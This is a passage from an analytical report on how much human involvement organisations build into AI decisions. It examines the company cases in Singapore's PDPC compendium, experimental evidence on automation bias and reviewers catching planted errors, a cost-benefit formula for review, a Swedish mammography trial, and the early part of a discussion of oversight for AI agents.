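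The government has relied on voluntary measures for drivers' pay. In the Ministry of Transport's *Ensuring fair ride-hailing platform commissions through fee monitoring* (2026), the minister ruled out regulating commissions or fares for now and pointed to principles on fair earnings that NTUC, its affiliated associations and the platform operators had developed together.

A dispute in Indonesia concerned this kind of harm. The country's competition regulator found that Grab had favoured drivers who worked through a partner company, and fined the two firms more than US$3 million (Arab News, *Indonesia's anti-trust watchdog levies $3 million in fines on Grab and partner*). The partner rented cars to drivers, and the regulator alleged that Grab had adjusted its algorithm to give those drivers more rides (Mulia, *Grab Indonesia wins legal battle against competition watchdog*). A district court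 found no violation and overturned the decision. The Supreme Court upheld that result (Damazo-Santos, 2021, *Grab Indonesia wins in Supreme Court over discriminatory practices fine*).

The case is therefore not evidence that Grab discriminated. But the allegation was about how trips were divided between two groups of drivers, so nobody could have confirmed or refuted it by checking trips one at a time. Grab can reasonably leave humans out of each allocation, provided that somebody compares earnings across groups and drivers can challenge the results.

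### The compendium's 13 stated choices

The first volume of PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* appeared in January 2020 with eight company cases. A second volume followed later that year with eight more, four of them from AI Singapore, a national programme that builds AI systems with companies. Thirteen of the 16 cases state a level of human involvement. None rates both probability and severity as high or low, so the third column below records any information in the case about how likely or serious an error would be.

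| Organisation | Decision | Likelihood or seriousness of errors | Level | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS Bank | Which money-laundering alerts staff review | Errors likelier when the model's confidence is low | Over | Efficiency, balanced against missed cases |
| HSBC | Whether to grant a personal loan | Not stated | In | Large customer base and strong regulatory scrutiny |
| Visa | Which cards are likely to be used for travel | Effect on cardholders considered but not rated | Over | Effects on cardholders and marketing; too many cards to check |
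| Callsign | How to develop a model that verifies identities | Not stated | Over | None; clients help choose the level for their own use |
| Ngee Ann Polytechnic | Which applicants to interview | Direct impact on students, especially those not selected | Over | Not missing deserving applicants |
| MSD | Which employees may leave | Possible unfair treatment, such as over benefits | In | Sensitivity of the subject |
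| Omada Health | Which messages health coaches send | Not stated | In | Coaches need to empathise with participants |
| IBM | Which product batches to inspect | False alarms preferable to selling defective products | In, later over | Faster inspection |
| RenalTeam | Which dialysis patients may need hospital care | Errors can affect patients' lives | In | Patient safety |
| Sompo | Which accident claims to investigate | Not stated | Over | None, though the aim was efficiency and fraud detection |
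| City of Darwin | How to use reports on street movements | Not stated | In | No autonomous decisions |
| Microsoft (hypothetical) | Answering insurance questions; deciding claims | A rejected claim could harm the claimant | Over for questions, in for claims | Complexity and possible harm |
| TAIGER | What information to extract from documents | Not stated | In, later over | Verifying accuracy in the early phases |

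### DBS Bank's money-laundering alerts

DBS, the largest bank in Southeast Asia by assets, is the only company in either volume to mention the matrix. Its existing system, which did not use AI, raised alerts about suspicious transactions, but many of the alerts were false. DBS added a model that estimates whether each alert is false. If the model is highly confident that an alert is false, nobody reviews it. Staff review the rest, looking most closely at those with a high risk rating.

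PDPC reports that DBS weighed the gain in efficiency against the danger of missing something, presumably real money laundering. The matrix does not literally cover that danger, because the victims of money laundering are not the people the decision is about. So DBS, the only company that mentions the matrix, seems to have sensibly interpreted it more broadly than PDPC wrote it.

The label "human-over-the-loop" fits only part of the arrangement, since nobody looks at the alerts the model clears. DBS tracks the model's performance every month and reviews it every six months. These checks could reveal that the model is getting worse, but probably not that it had cleared a particular launderer.

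Before relying on the model, DBS ran it alongside the existing system for four months, on about 4,600 alerts from some 2,500 customers. PDPC does not report how many real cases the model would have missed. Suppose the model would have closed half the alerts and staff found nothing suspicious in them. By the rule of three, an approximation for tests that find no errors, the bank could be about 95% confident only that fewer than one in 770 closed alerts was a real case. To judge whether that rate is acceptable, the bank would need to know how much money a missed case could involve.

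### Reviewing only some of the results

Sompo, an insurer, and Ngee Ann Polytechnic, a college, also have staff review only some of the AI's results. Sompo immediately pays claims that its model classifies as safe and sends suspicious ones to investigators. If the model wrongly clears a fraudulent claim, Sompo loses money, but an honest claimant does not lose a payment because of the model's output alone.

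Ngee Ann invites the applicants its software selects to an interview, and lecturers read all the other applications, so they can correct a mistaken rejection. A mistaken invitation wastes some interview time. Both organisations have staff review the cases where an error would hurt the person concerned. They call their approach human-over-the-loop, but by PDPC's definitions these refusals are human-in-the-loop, because a person must act before anyone is refused.

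In PDPC's second volume, Microsoft argues that a human should make the decision if a bot processes insurance claims, because a rejection could harm the claimant. Sompo's system approves some claims without a human, but this fits Microsoft's reasoning because an approval does not harm the claimant.

IBM's arrangement protects its customers less. Its engineers at first reviewed every prediction about the quality of a hardware batch, but later reviewed only batches that the model flagged as high-risk. A defective batch labelled low-risk could therefore reach customers unexamined. IBM prefers false alarms to missed defects, which suggests that it set the model to flag batches cautiously. PDPC reports that the model's predictions were 85% consistent with actual defect rates, against a target of 80%, but does not report how many errors were false alarms and how many were missed defects.

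IBM and TAIGER, which makes software that extracts information from documents, both reduced human involvement over time. TAIGER's clients verify the extracted information at first and later check it on a schedule. This is a good way to handle a new system whose error rate is still unknown. Neither company reports how accurate its system had to be before the change. Without a figure, a company could easily reduce the checks just because people are tired of them.

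Human review used up most of the time that Ngee Ann Polytechnic could have saved with AI. Staff used to spend 470 hours reading more than 4,000 applications. The software read them in two hours, but lecturers still had work to do, so the total saving was 135 hours and about 71% of the original workload remained. The polytechnic had good reason to accept this because the model was only 76% accurate.

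### Scale, cost and customer satisfaction

HSBC and Visa drew opposite conclusions from having many customers. HSBC cited its customer base of more than 40 million and strong regulatory scrutiny as reasons to keep a human in the loop for all its AI systems. For personal loans, a neural network scores each application, and staff consider the score, the applicant's debts and credit history before deciding. Visa, with millions of cards in use, found it impractical to check each forecast by hand, much as Grab did with trips.

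The difference in potential harm could justify both choices. A wrongful loan refusal can disrupt someone's life, whereas an error in Visa's forecast might mean that a cardholder misses a travel offer. But HSBC did not make this argument. It applied one level of human oversight to everything, so it did not need the matrix to choose between levels.

Visa's case is also hard to reconcile with the food shop's. A missed travel offer is about as minor as an unwanted food recommendation, yet Visa chose human-over-the-loop and the shop chose human-out-of-the-loop. Visa reasoned that it only supplies a score and the card-issuing bank makes the final selection. From the bank's side, this looks more like human-in-the-loop, because the AI provides input and the bank decides. A supplier and its client can therefore label the same system differently, so each should specify whose decision it is describing.

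Callsign, which sells identity checks to banks and other businesses, notes that a bank may want less human intervention for corporate customers than for retail ones, because interrupting a corporate transaction could have serious consequences. This choice runs contrary to the matrix, but it makes sense if intervention delays the payment. Less intervention could also let through a fraudulent payment, which might be very large for a corporate account. The bank has to compare the harm from delay with the harm from fraud, and a single severity rating would not show the two separately.

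Callsign also suggests that a bank may reduce human involvement because customer feedback is expensive to handle or customer satisfaction scores are poor.

### Advice to nurses, coaches and managers

The clearest comparison of human and machine errors in either volume comes from RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres. For a month, nurses recorded which patients they expected to need hospital care. AI Singapore then ran its model on the same patients' data and compared both sets of predictions with what happened. The model's *precision*, the share of flagged patients who did go to hospital, was 36% higher than the nurses'.

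Precision measures false alarms, not missed cases, and missing a patient who needs hospital care is the more dangerous error. PDPC gives no figure for how often the model did this. RenalTeam leaves the final decision to the nurses and offers them the model as a second opinion. The trial measured the nurses and the model separately, so it did not test how well nurses decide with the model's help.

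Omada Health, an American digital health coaching company, keeps a human in the loop because its coaches know the participants and can empathise with them. Its software suggests messages, which the coaches review before sending. Omada assessed the probability of negative health outcomes before developing its models, but PDPC does not connect that assessment to the level of human oversight Omada chose.

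At MSD, a pharmaceutical company, a model flags employees who seem likely to leave, and managers decide what to do. Keeping a human in the loop stops the model from changing anyone's benefits by itself, but a manager could still treat an employee unfairly because of the score. MSD therefore restricted the results to selected leaders and trained users to interpret them. An organisation that only picks a level of oversight from the matrix could easily forget these precautions.

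In the City of Darwin, Australia, staff review reports that AI produces from street cameras, such as counts of pedestrians and vehicles. The staff can reject a bad report, but the cameras have already recorded the people. The level of human involvement therefore does little to protect privacy, which the city addressed separately by anonymising the data and commissioning an independent privacy assessment.

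### Three cases without a stated level

UCARE.AI predicts hospital bills for patients at four Singapore hospitals. Its compendium entry does not give a level of human oversight. In the 2019 edition of the Framework, PDPC mentioned possible concerns about it being a "human-out-of-the-loop" system. In the same passage, PDPC described a manual override that could safely terminate the algorithms, which does not fit its definition of that level.

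The hospitals protected patients mainly through a price guarantee, not through human oversight of the AI. For six procedures, including gallbladder and tonsil removal, they promised to charge the price the system first quoted, even if the patient needed additional treatment. If the quote was too low, the hospital paid the difference. This eliminated the risk of patients being charged more than the quote for those procedures, which a human reviewer could not promise to do. An overestimate could still discourage someone from having an operation.

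Google also relied on other safeguards for a tool that recognises celebrities in videos. It limited the tool to a fixed list of people, vetted each customer and let celebrities opt out, but left users to decide how much humans should be involved. VersaFleet, which plans delivery routes, lets users override any recommendation before dispatch but does not name this arrangement.

### How often the matrix decided

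In four of the 13 cases (Ngee Ann, MSD, RenalTeam and Microsoft), harm to the people affected seems to be the main reason for the chosen level of oversight. DBS, Visa and IBM weighed some form of harm against efficiency or feasibility. The other six gave reasons such as regulatory scrutiny, empathy or early checks on accuracy, or gave no clear reason. Sorting the cases takes some judgement, but a more generous count would not change the result much. None of the cases describes an organisation rating both probability and severity, finding its cell in the matrix and choosing a level from it.

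The published cases contain almost nothing about the probability of harm. DBS comes closest, using a confidence figure for each alert instead of one rating for the whole system. Several companies measured their models' accuracy and could have used the results to estimate how often harm would occur, but they presented accuracy as a sign of quality.

None of the 13 companies chose human-out-of-the-loop, although DBS, IBM and Sompo let some results through without individual review. This may be because companies were reluctant to tell a regulator that nobody was overseeing their AI. "Human-over-the-loop" sounds more responsible, and PDPC's definition is loose enough to cover many arrangements.

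### The limits of this evidence

PDPC writes that the organisations in the compendium "came forward" to share their practices, so they are not a random sample. It hoped their cases would inspire others. Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework* reported in January 2020 that more than 15 organisations had adopted the Framework, and quoted the minister responsible as saying of the guidance and cases that "what we want is to engender trust in this technology". A company that found the matrix useless would have had little reason to volunteer its account, and PDPC little reason to publish it.

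Some of the companies had also helped to shape the Framework. PDPC thanked DBS, Grab, MSD and UCARE.AI, among others, for their feedback on the 2019 edition. They were therefore not independent judges of the Framework, though they may have understood it better than most.

The cases largely consist of what companies reported about themselves. PDPC does not describe checking their accounts, and it disclaims responsibility for any inaccuracies. It says the companies either implemented the recommended practices or aligned their own with them. A bank that had always required staff to approve loans could truthfully say its practices were aligned without changing anything, so readers cannot tell from the cases whether the matrix changed any company's decision.

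Most of the reported outcomes concern speed, accuracy or satisfaction. Sompo paid 10 to 20% of its customers within minutes. When Ngee Ann Polytechnic asked applicants for feedback at the end of an online chat, 92% were satisfied with the software, but that shows little about whether the software assessed them fairly. UCARE.AI's hospitals had received no complaints about its predictions. TAIGER won some projects from competitors, partly because clients liked its governance.

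Darwin reported a 38% fall in commercial break-ins, which is closer to a measure of harm. However, the period ran from August 2019 to July 2020, which included the first months of the pandemic. The city was also installing new cameras and street lighting as well as AI. No company in either volume reported how often its staff overruled the AI, or how many people its decisions harmed before and after it chose a level of human involvement.

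## Testing whether human involvement reduces harm

The matrix recommends more human involvement in decisions with more potential harm, on the assumption that humans will catch the AI's errors. PDPC's company cases can't show whether humans catch them, but researchers have tested this, mostly in medicine, by giving people AI output with known errors and counting how many they correct. Some reviewers catch most of the errors, and others make the AI's results worse.

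### Automation bias

One common reason for missed errors is *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A loan officer may refuse a good applicant because the model recommends refusal, or fail to question a bad application because the model raised no warning. A missing warning is often harder to deal with than a wrong recommendation. A review of software that drafts clinical notes, *For the record*, similarly reports that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot.

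The usual signs of automation bias are very high approval rates, very short review times and missed *planted errors*, which are mistakes that the organisation inserts on purpose to test its reviewers. High approval rates are weak evidence on their own. Suppose 2% of a system's outputs are harmful:

| Reviewer | Outputs approved | Harmful outputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 100% |
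| Catches 60% of harmful outputs and wrongly overturns 3% of good ones | 96% | 60% |
| Rejects 4% of outputs at random | 96% | 4% |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |

The second and third reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches 15 times as many harmful outputs. The best reviewer has a higher approval rate than either of them, so a rejection target would make that reviewer's work worse.

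Low approval rates can mislead too. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to study how 75 health professionals in New York handled AI drafts of replies to patients. They used 19.4% of the drafts, but this doesn't necessarily mean they reviewed strictly, because the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

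Short review times are better evidence of inadequate review when the task could not be done in that time. If a loan file takes two minutes to read and an officer usually approves one after eight seconds, the officer is not reading the files. But a reviewer can spend two minutes on a file and still miss an error, so only a test with known errors measures whether reviewers catch them.

### Experiments with planted errors

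Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains that they then checked whether the physicians had removed the errors before "sending" the replies. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the physicians sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 75% considered the drafts safe.

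Some physicians evidently edited a faulty draft and left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of careful review would overestimate how many errors its staff caught. The experiment did not measure how many errors the physicians would have made if they had written the replies themselves, so it can't show whether patients would be better off without the drafts.

Training people to use AI does not necessarily stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. In it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician reports that those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who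 received error-free ones. About 30% of the physicians did not consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

The comparison group received correct suggestions, so part of that difference may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. But bad advice can also be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they had been before receiving it.

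The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens add such work by making reviewers fill in a form to reject a recommendation but only click once to accept it.

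The largest effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment used no real AI system, and few hospitals would keep using one that was wrong so often, so these figures do not predict what would happen in a clinic.

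### Evidence that reviewers catch errors

Reviewers seem to do better when they know the subject and have a reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the other nine paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When studies did find the bias in experts doing realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker.

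In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant *hallucinations*, meaning false or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually identified them, and the combination of cardiologist and model led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations that nobody noticed.

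*For the record* reports an even clearer benefit from human review, which cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians can compare a note with what they remember of the conversation, an advantage that a loan officer checking a credit score doesn't have.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested for automation bias in a real clinic. If physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it, but a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the physicians would have caught a serious error, because the comparison did not test them with one.

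A hospital has to test human oversight separately for each task, because this evidence doesn't support a general claim that humans can or can't oversee AI. Its clinicians could reliably correct speech-recognition notes but miss two thirds of the errors in drafted messages.

### When a review is worth its cost

The World Economic Forum's self-assessment guide recommends human-in-the-loop where human judgement can significantly improve a decision, and a simple calculation can show whether it does. Let

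- *p* be the chance that an output is harmful
- *L* be the loss from a harmful output
- *d* be the share of harmful outputs that the reviewer catches
- *f* be the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns
- *M* be the loss from wrongly overturning a good output
- *c* be the cost of one review.

A review pays when

*p* · *d* · *L* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *M* > *c*

The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the second is the harm the reviewer causes. The earlier calculations for the bank and the lender left out the second term, which amounts to assuming that reviewers never overturn a good decision.

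The figures in the table below are invented for illustration. In both cases, 2% of outputs are harmful, the reviewer catches 60% of those and wrongly overturns 3% of the good ones, and each review costs S$5.

| Average per output | *L* = S$10,000, *M* = S$1,000 | *L* = S$100, *M* = S$50 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | S$120.00 | S$1.20 |
| Harm caused | S$29.40 | S$1.47 |
| Cost of the review | S$5.00 | S$5.00 |
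| Result | Gain of about S$86 | Loss of about S$5 |

In the low-loss case, the reviewer would do more harm than good even if the review were free. A reviewer who made no mistakes would still prevent only S$2 of harm per review, and each review costs S$5. The organisation should leave humans out of these decisions or find a much cheaper way to check them.

In the high-loss case, review produces a net gain if the reviewer catches more than about 17% of harmful outputs. A reviewer who caught roughly 30%, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, would still produce a gain of about S$26. This supports the matrix's assumption that severe harm justifies more human involvement, even when the reviewers are not very good. But the gain disappears if the reviewer wrongly overturns more than about 12% of good outputs.

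The gain can also disappear if the AI improves. If only 0.5% of outputs are harmful instead of 2%, the same review prevents S$30 of harm, causes almost S$30 of harm and costs S$5. The organisation would then lose about S$5 on each review, so it has to repeat the calculation whenever it updates the model.

The share of errors caught should be weighted by severity. Suppose a system makes 90 errors that cost S$100 each and ten that cost S$10,000 each, and reviewers catch 58 of the minor errors and two of the severe ones. They have caught 60% of the errors but prevented only about 24% of the loss. Calculating the value of review separately for each kind of error avoids this problem.

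For human-over-the-loop, *d* is the share of harmful outputs that the supervisor notices and stops in time, and *c* is the cost of supervision divided by the number of outputs. The formula leaves out some reasons for keeping a human involved, such as a legal requirement or an applicant's wish for a person to consider their case. It also treats the organisation's costs and its customers' losses as interchangeable.

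### Comparing reviewers with the AI alone

An organisation deciding whether to add a human reviewer needs to know how the AI performs with and without one. Most experiments instead compare people who have AI help with people who don't. That comparison is useful to a hospital considering an AI system, but it can make human review look effective when the AI produced the improvement.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But only 171 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations.

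The pooled experiments varied widely, and few tested the AI alone, so the average can't predict the result in a particular company. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the results, with only small checks by the researchers. However, when the researchers excluded eight outlying experiments, the human-AI combination still did 0.20 standard deviations worse.

The result also matches their earlier analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The average concealed a large difference:

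| Which was better alone | Combination compared with the better one |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, but together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone only 55%, and the two together 69%. The people judging hotel reviews must have overturned more correct AI answers than wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

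The matrix leads an organisation to add human involvement as harm increases, whether or not its staff are better at the task than the AI. Where the AI is better, giving a person the final decision may produce more errors in the cases where errors do the most damage. But the experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, not harm. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than the AI overall could still be worth having if they prevent the few that would cause severe harm.

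People can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

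Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments give people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received explanations of the AI's advice but no such feedback, humans and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the pair tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, although the uncertainty range included zero.

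None of the studies varied feedback alone, so something else could explain the difference. Feedback is still a plausible explanation, because a reviewer who never learns which approvals were mistakes has no way to discover when the AI is unreliable. Many real reviewers never get this feedback.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, had raised the broader problem before most of these experiments, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that such policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human in charge. His list did not include Singapore's Framework, but the second criticism applies to any company that cites human-in-the-loop as a safeguard without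 testing it. (Southeast Asian governments have since warned about rubber-stamping in their own regional guidance.)

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for matching human involvement to risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI-supported group, researchers used an AI risk score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

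*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of all scans. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the system hid its marks on suspicious areas until they had finished their own reading.

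| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening detected 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a stricter test, because it includes cancers that the radiologists missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 12% fewer of these in the AI-supported group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening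 was not much worse on this measure, and it did. Screening also caught 80.5% of all cancers in the AI-supported group, compared with 73.8% in the other group.

The radiologists did not always follow the AI. Hernström and colleagues had told them to recall women for more tests if the AI ranked their scans in the highest 1% of risk, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 recalls, and if nearly all of the additional women were healthy, false alarms would have risen by about half.

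Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would look harder for cancer if they knew a scan was high-risk, and would raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was low-risk. This approach uses people's tendency to follow a machine instead of trying to eliminate that tendency. But a radiologist may look less carefully when the AI has wrongly given a cancer a low score, so the researchers had to follow the women for two years.

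The trial bears on the matrix because it supports directing human effort to the cases where harm is most likely. The group with far fewer readings did at least as well, so the trial doesn't show that more human involvement always means less harm. It also compared one radiologist with two, so it didn't test screening without a radiologist. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

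The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. It changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the benefit came from the risk scores, the delayed marks or the second reading of high-risk scans. Another hospital could copy the whole procedure with some confidence, but copying only the part that saves money would be risky.

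### What to measure

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing, including when it happens and how it can fail. A deploying organisation can do the same by estimating each quantity in the formula. The intervals below are suggested for a bank or hospital that reviews thousands of outputs a month.

| Quantity | How to measure it | How often |
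|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful outputs caught (*d*) | Plant errors of known severity among normal cases | Every month |
| Share of good outputs wrongly overturned (*f*) | Have a second person recheck a random sample of overturned outputs | Every month |
| Chance of a harmful output (*p*) | Have experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output | Every quarter and after each model update |
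| Review time and approval rate | Use system logs, separately for each reviewer | Every week |
| Harm that reached people | Count complaints, reversed decisions and later outcomes | Every quarter, with follow-up long enough for the harm to appear |

The organisation should also save the AI's original output alongside the final decision. It can then calculate what would have happened without the reviewer, the comparison missing from most experiments.

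Planted errors work better when they are taken from real past mistakes, because reviewers may learn to recognise invented ones. They should include omissions as well as wrong statements. Staff should know that tests happen but not when, and the organisation must be able to stop a planted error before it affects anybody. Where it can't guarantee this, as in an emergency ward, it should test reviewers on copies of old cases.

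A few planted errors are too few to estimate reliably what share of errors reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 12 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. An organisation that reviews 5,000 outputs a month could plant 25 errors a month and reach 100 in four months, adding 0.5% to its reviewers' work. A small firm may need a year to reach 100, and should rely more on rechecking past decisions in the meantime.

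The organisation should repeat the tests early if it changes the model, the review screen or the number of cases per reviewer. Workload is easy to overlook because it can increase gradually. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green as saying that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Workload is a bigger problem with AI agents, which may request approval from the same person many times a day.

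The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, requiring that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns that requirement into questions for employers, such as which design choices reduce the bias and how often someone monitors the system for faults. These are good questions for a company in Singapore too, but awareness is a low standard. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on AI, and the wrong suggestions still lowered their scores.

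### Improving a review that misses too much

If reviewers catch too few errors, hiring more of them may not help. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if they missed errors independently. If they miss the same errors, which is likely when both have seen the same persuasive output, they will still catch only 60%.

A better approach is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because people and AI make different mistakes. Reviewers who start from the AI's answer may lose this advantage. Deciding independently takes longer, so an organisation might require it only for cases that could cause severe harm.

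Warnings about individual cases can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. The design partly repeated the earlier experiment in Pakistan, but one group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored significantly higher. However, the other models could share ChatGPT's mistake and show a green light for a wrong answer, which might make physicians even less likely to question it.

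An organisation can use planted errors to give reviewers the feedback that Berger and colleagues recommend, because it knows the right answer and can tell them immediately. It often can't do this with ordinary cases. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

The organisation can also divide the work so that people handle only the parts they do better. For example, a lender's staff might look only for circumstances missing from the model's data. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this finding is exploratory.

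If the catch rate is still too low after these changes, the organisation should assess the decision as if nobody were reviewing it, even if a staff member clicks "approve" on every case.

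## Applying the method to AI agents that take many actions

A credit model helps with the same decision every time, so an organisation can place that decision on the matrix. An AI agent receives a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with its software tools. Some steps could do far more harm than others, and nobody knows in advance exactly which ones the agent will take.

### Why one rating per agent fits poorly

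Suppose a travel company's agent takes 50 actions to rebook a tour group after an airline cancels a flight. In 47 of them, the agent reads bookings, searches for flights or holds seats that it can release later. In the other three, it cancels or buys non-refundable tickets.

If the company rates the agent by its worst action, staff have to approve 47 nearly harmless steps as well as the three dangerous ones. The agent could cancel a family's only way home without anyone checking if the company rates it by its typical action instead.

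A bank can rate each use of a fraud score before the system goes live, but the travel company can't rate every step in advance because its agent chooses the steps as it works. The company does know which tools the agent has and what each tool can change, so it can rate types of action, such as "search flights" or "cancel a ticket". Where the stakes vary within a type, it can split that type, for example by ticket price.

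### How small risks add up

Rating each action separately can make an agent look safer than it is. If every action has a 1% chance of a harmful error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* actions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one harmful error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | About 10% |
| 50 | About 39% |
| 100 | About 63% |
| 500 | About 99% |

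A company that drew the line between low and high probability at 5% would rate each action as low and the 50-action task as high. It can use the rating for an action to decide whether somebody should approve that action, and the rating for the task to decide whether to use the agent at all. To keep the chance of any error in 50 actions to 1%, the agent could make an error in only about one action in 5,000.

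The 39% chance of error includes both minor and severe errors. Only three of the rebooking agent's actions can do severe harm, so the chance of a severe error is about 3% per task, compared with about 38% for a minor one. Removing one of those three actions would cut the severe risk by about a third, while removing 20 searches would not change it.

An agent's errors are often not independent. An agent that misunderstands its goal may get every step wrong. In the extreme case, if an agent gets all 50 actions wrong in 1% of tasks and none wrong in the rest, the error rate per action is still 1%, but only one task in 100 contains an error. An early mistake can also grow. For example, an agent might invent a stock figure and later order far too much because of it. But an agent may also notice and correct its own mistakes, so the simple calculation can overstate the harm.

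### Singapore's framework for agents

IMDA published Singapore's guidance on these problems, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It updated the framework in May with case studies and changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

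IMDA keeps the two axes of the 2020 method. It defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, which correspond to PDPC's probability and severity. It doesn't print the matrix or ask for ratings of high and low, but lists factors that affect each axis:

| Axis | Factor | What raises the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Field of use | Little tolerance for error, or critical processes that depend on the agent |
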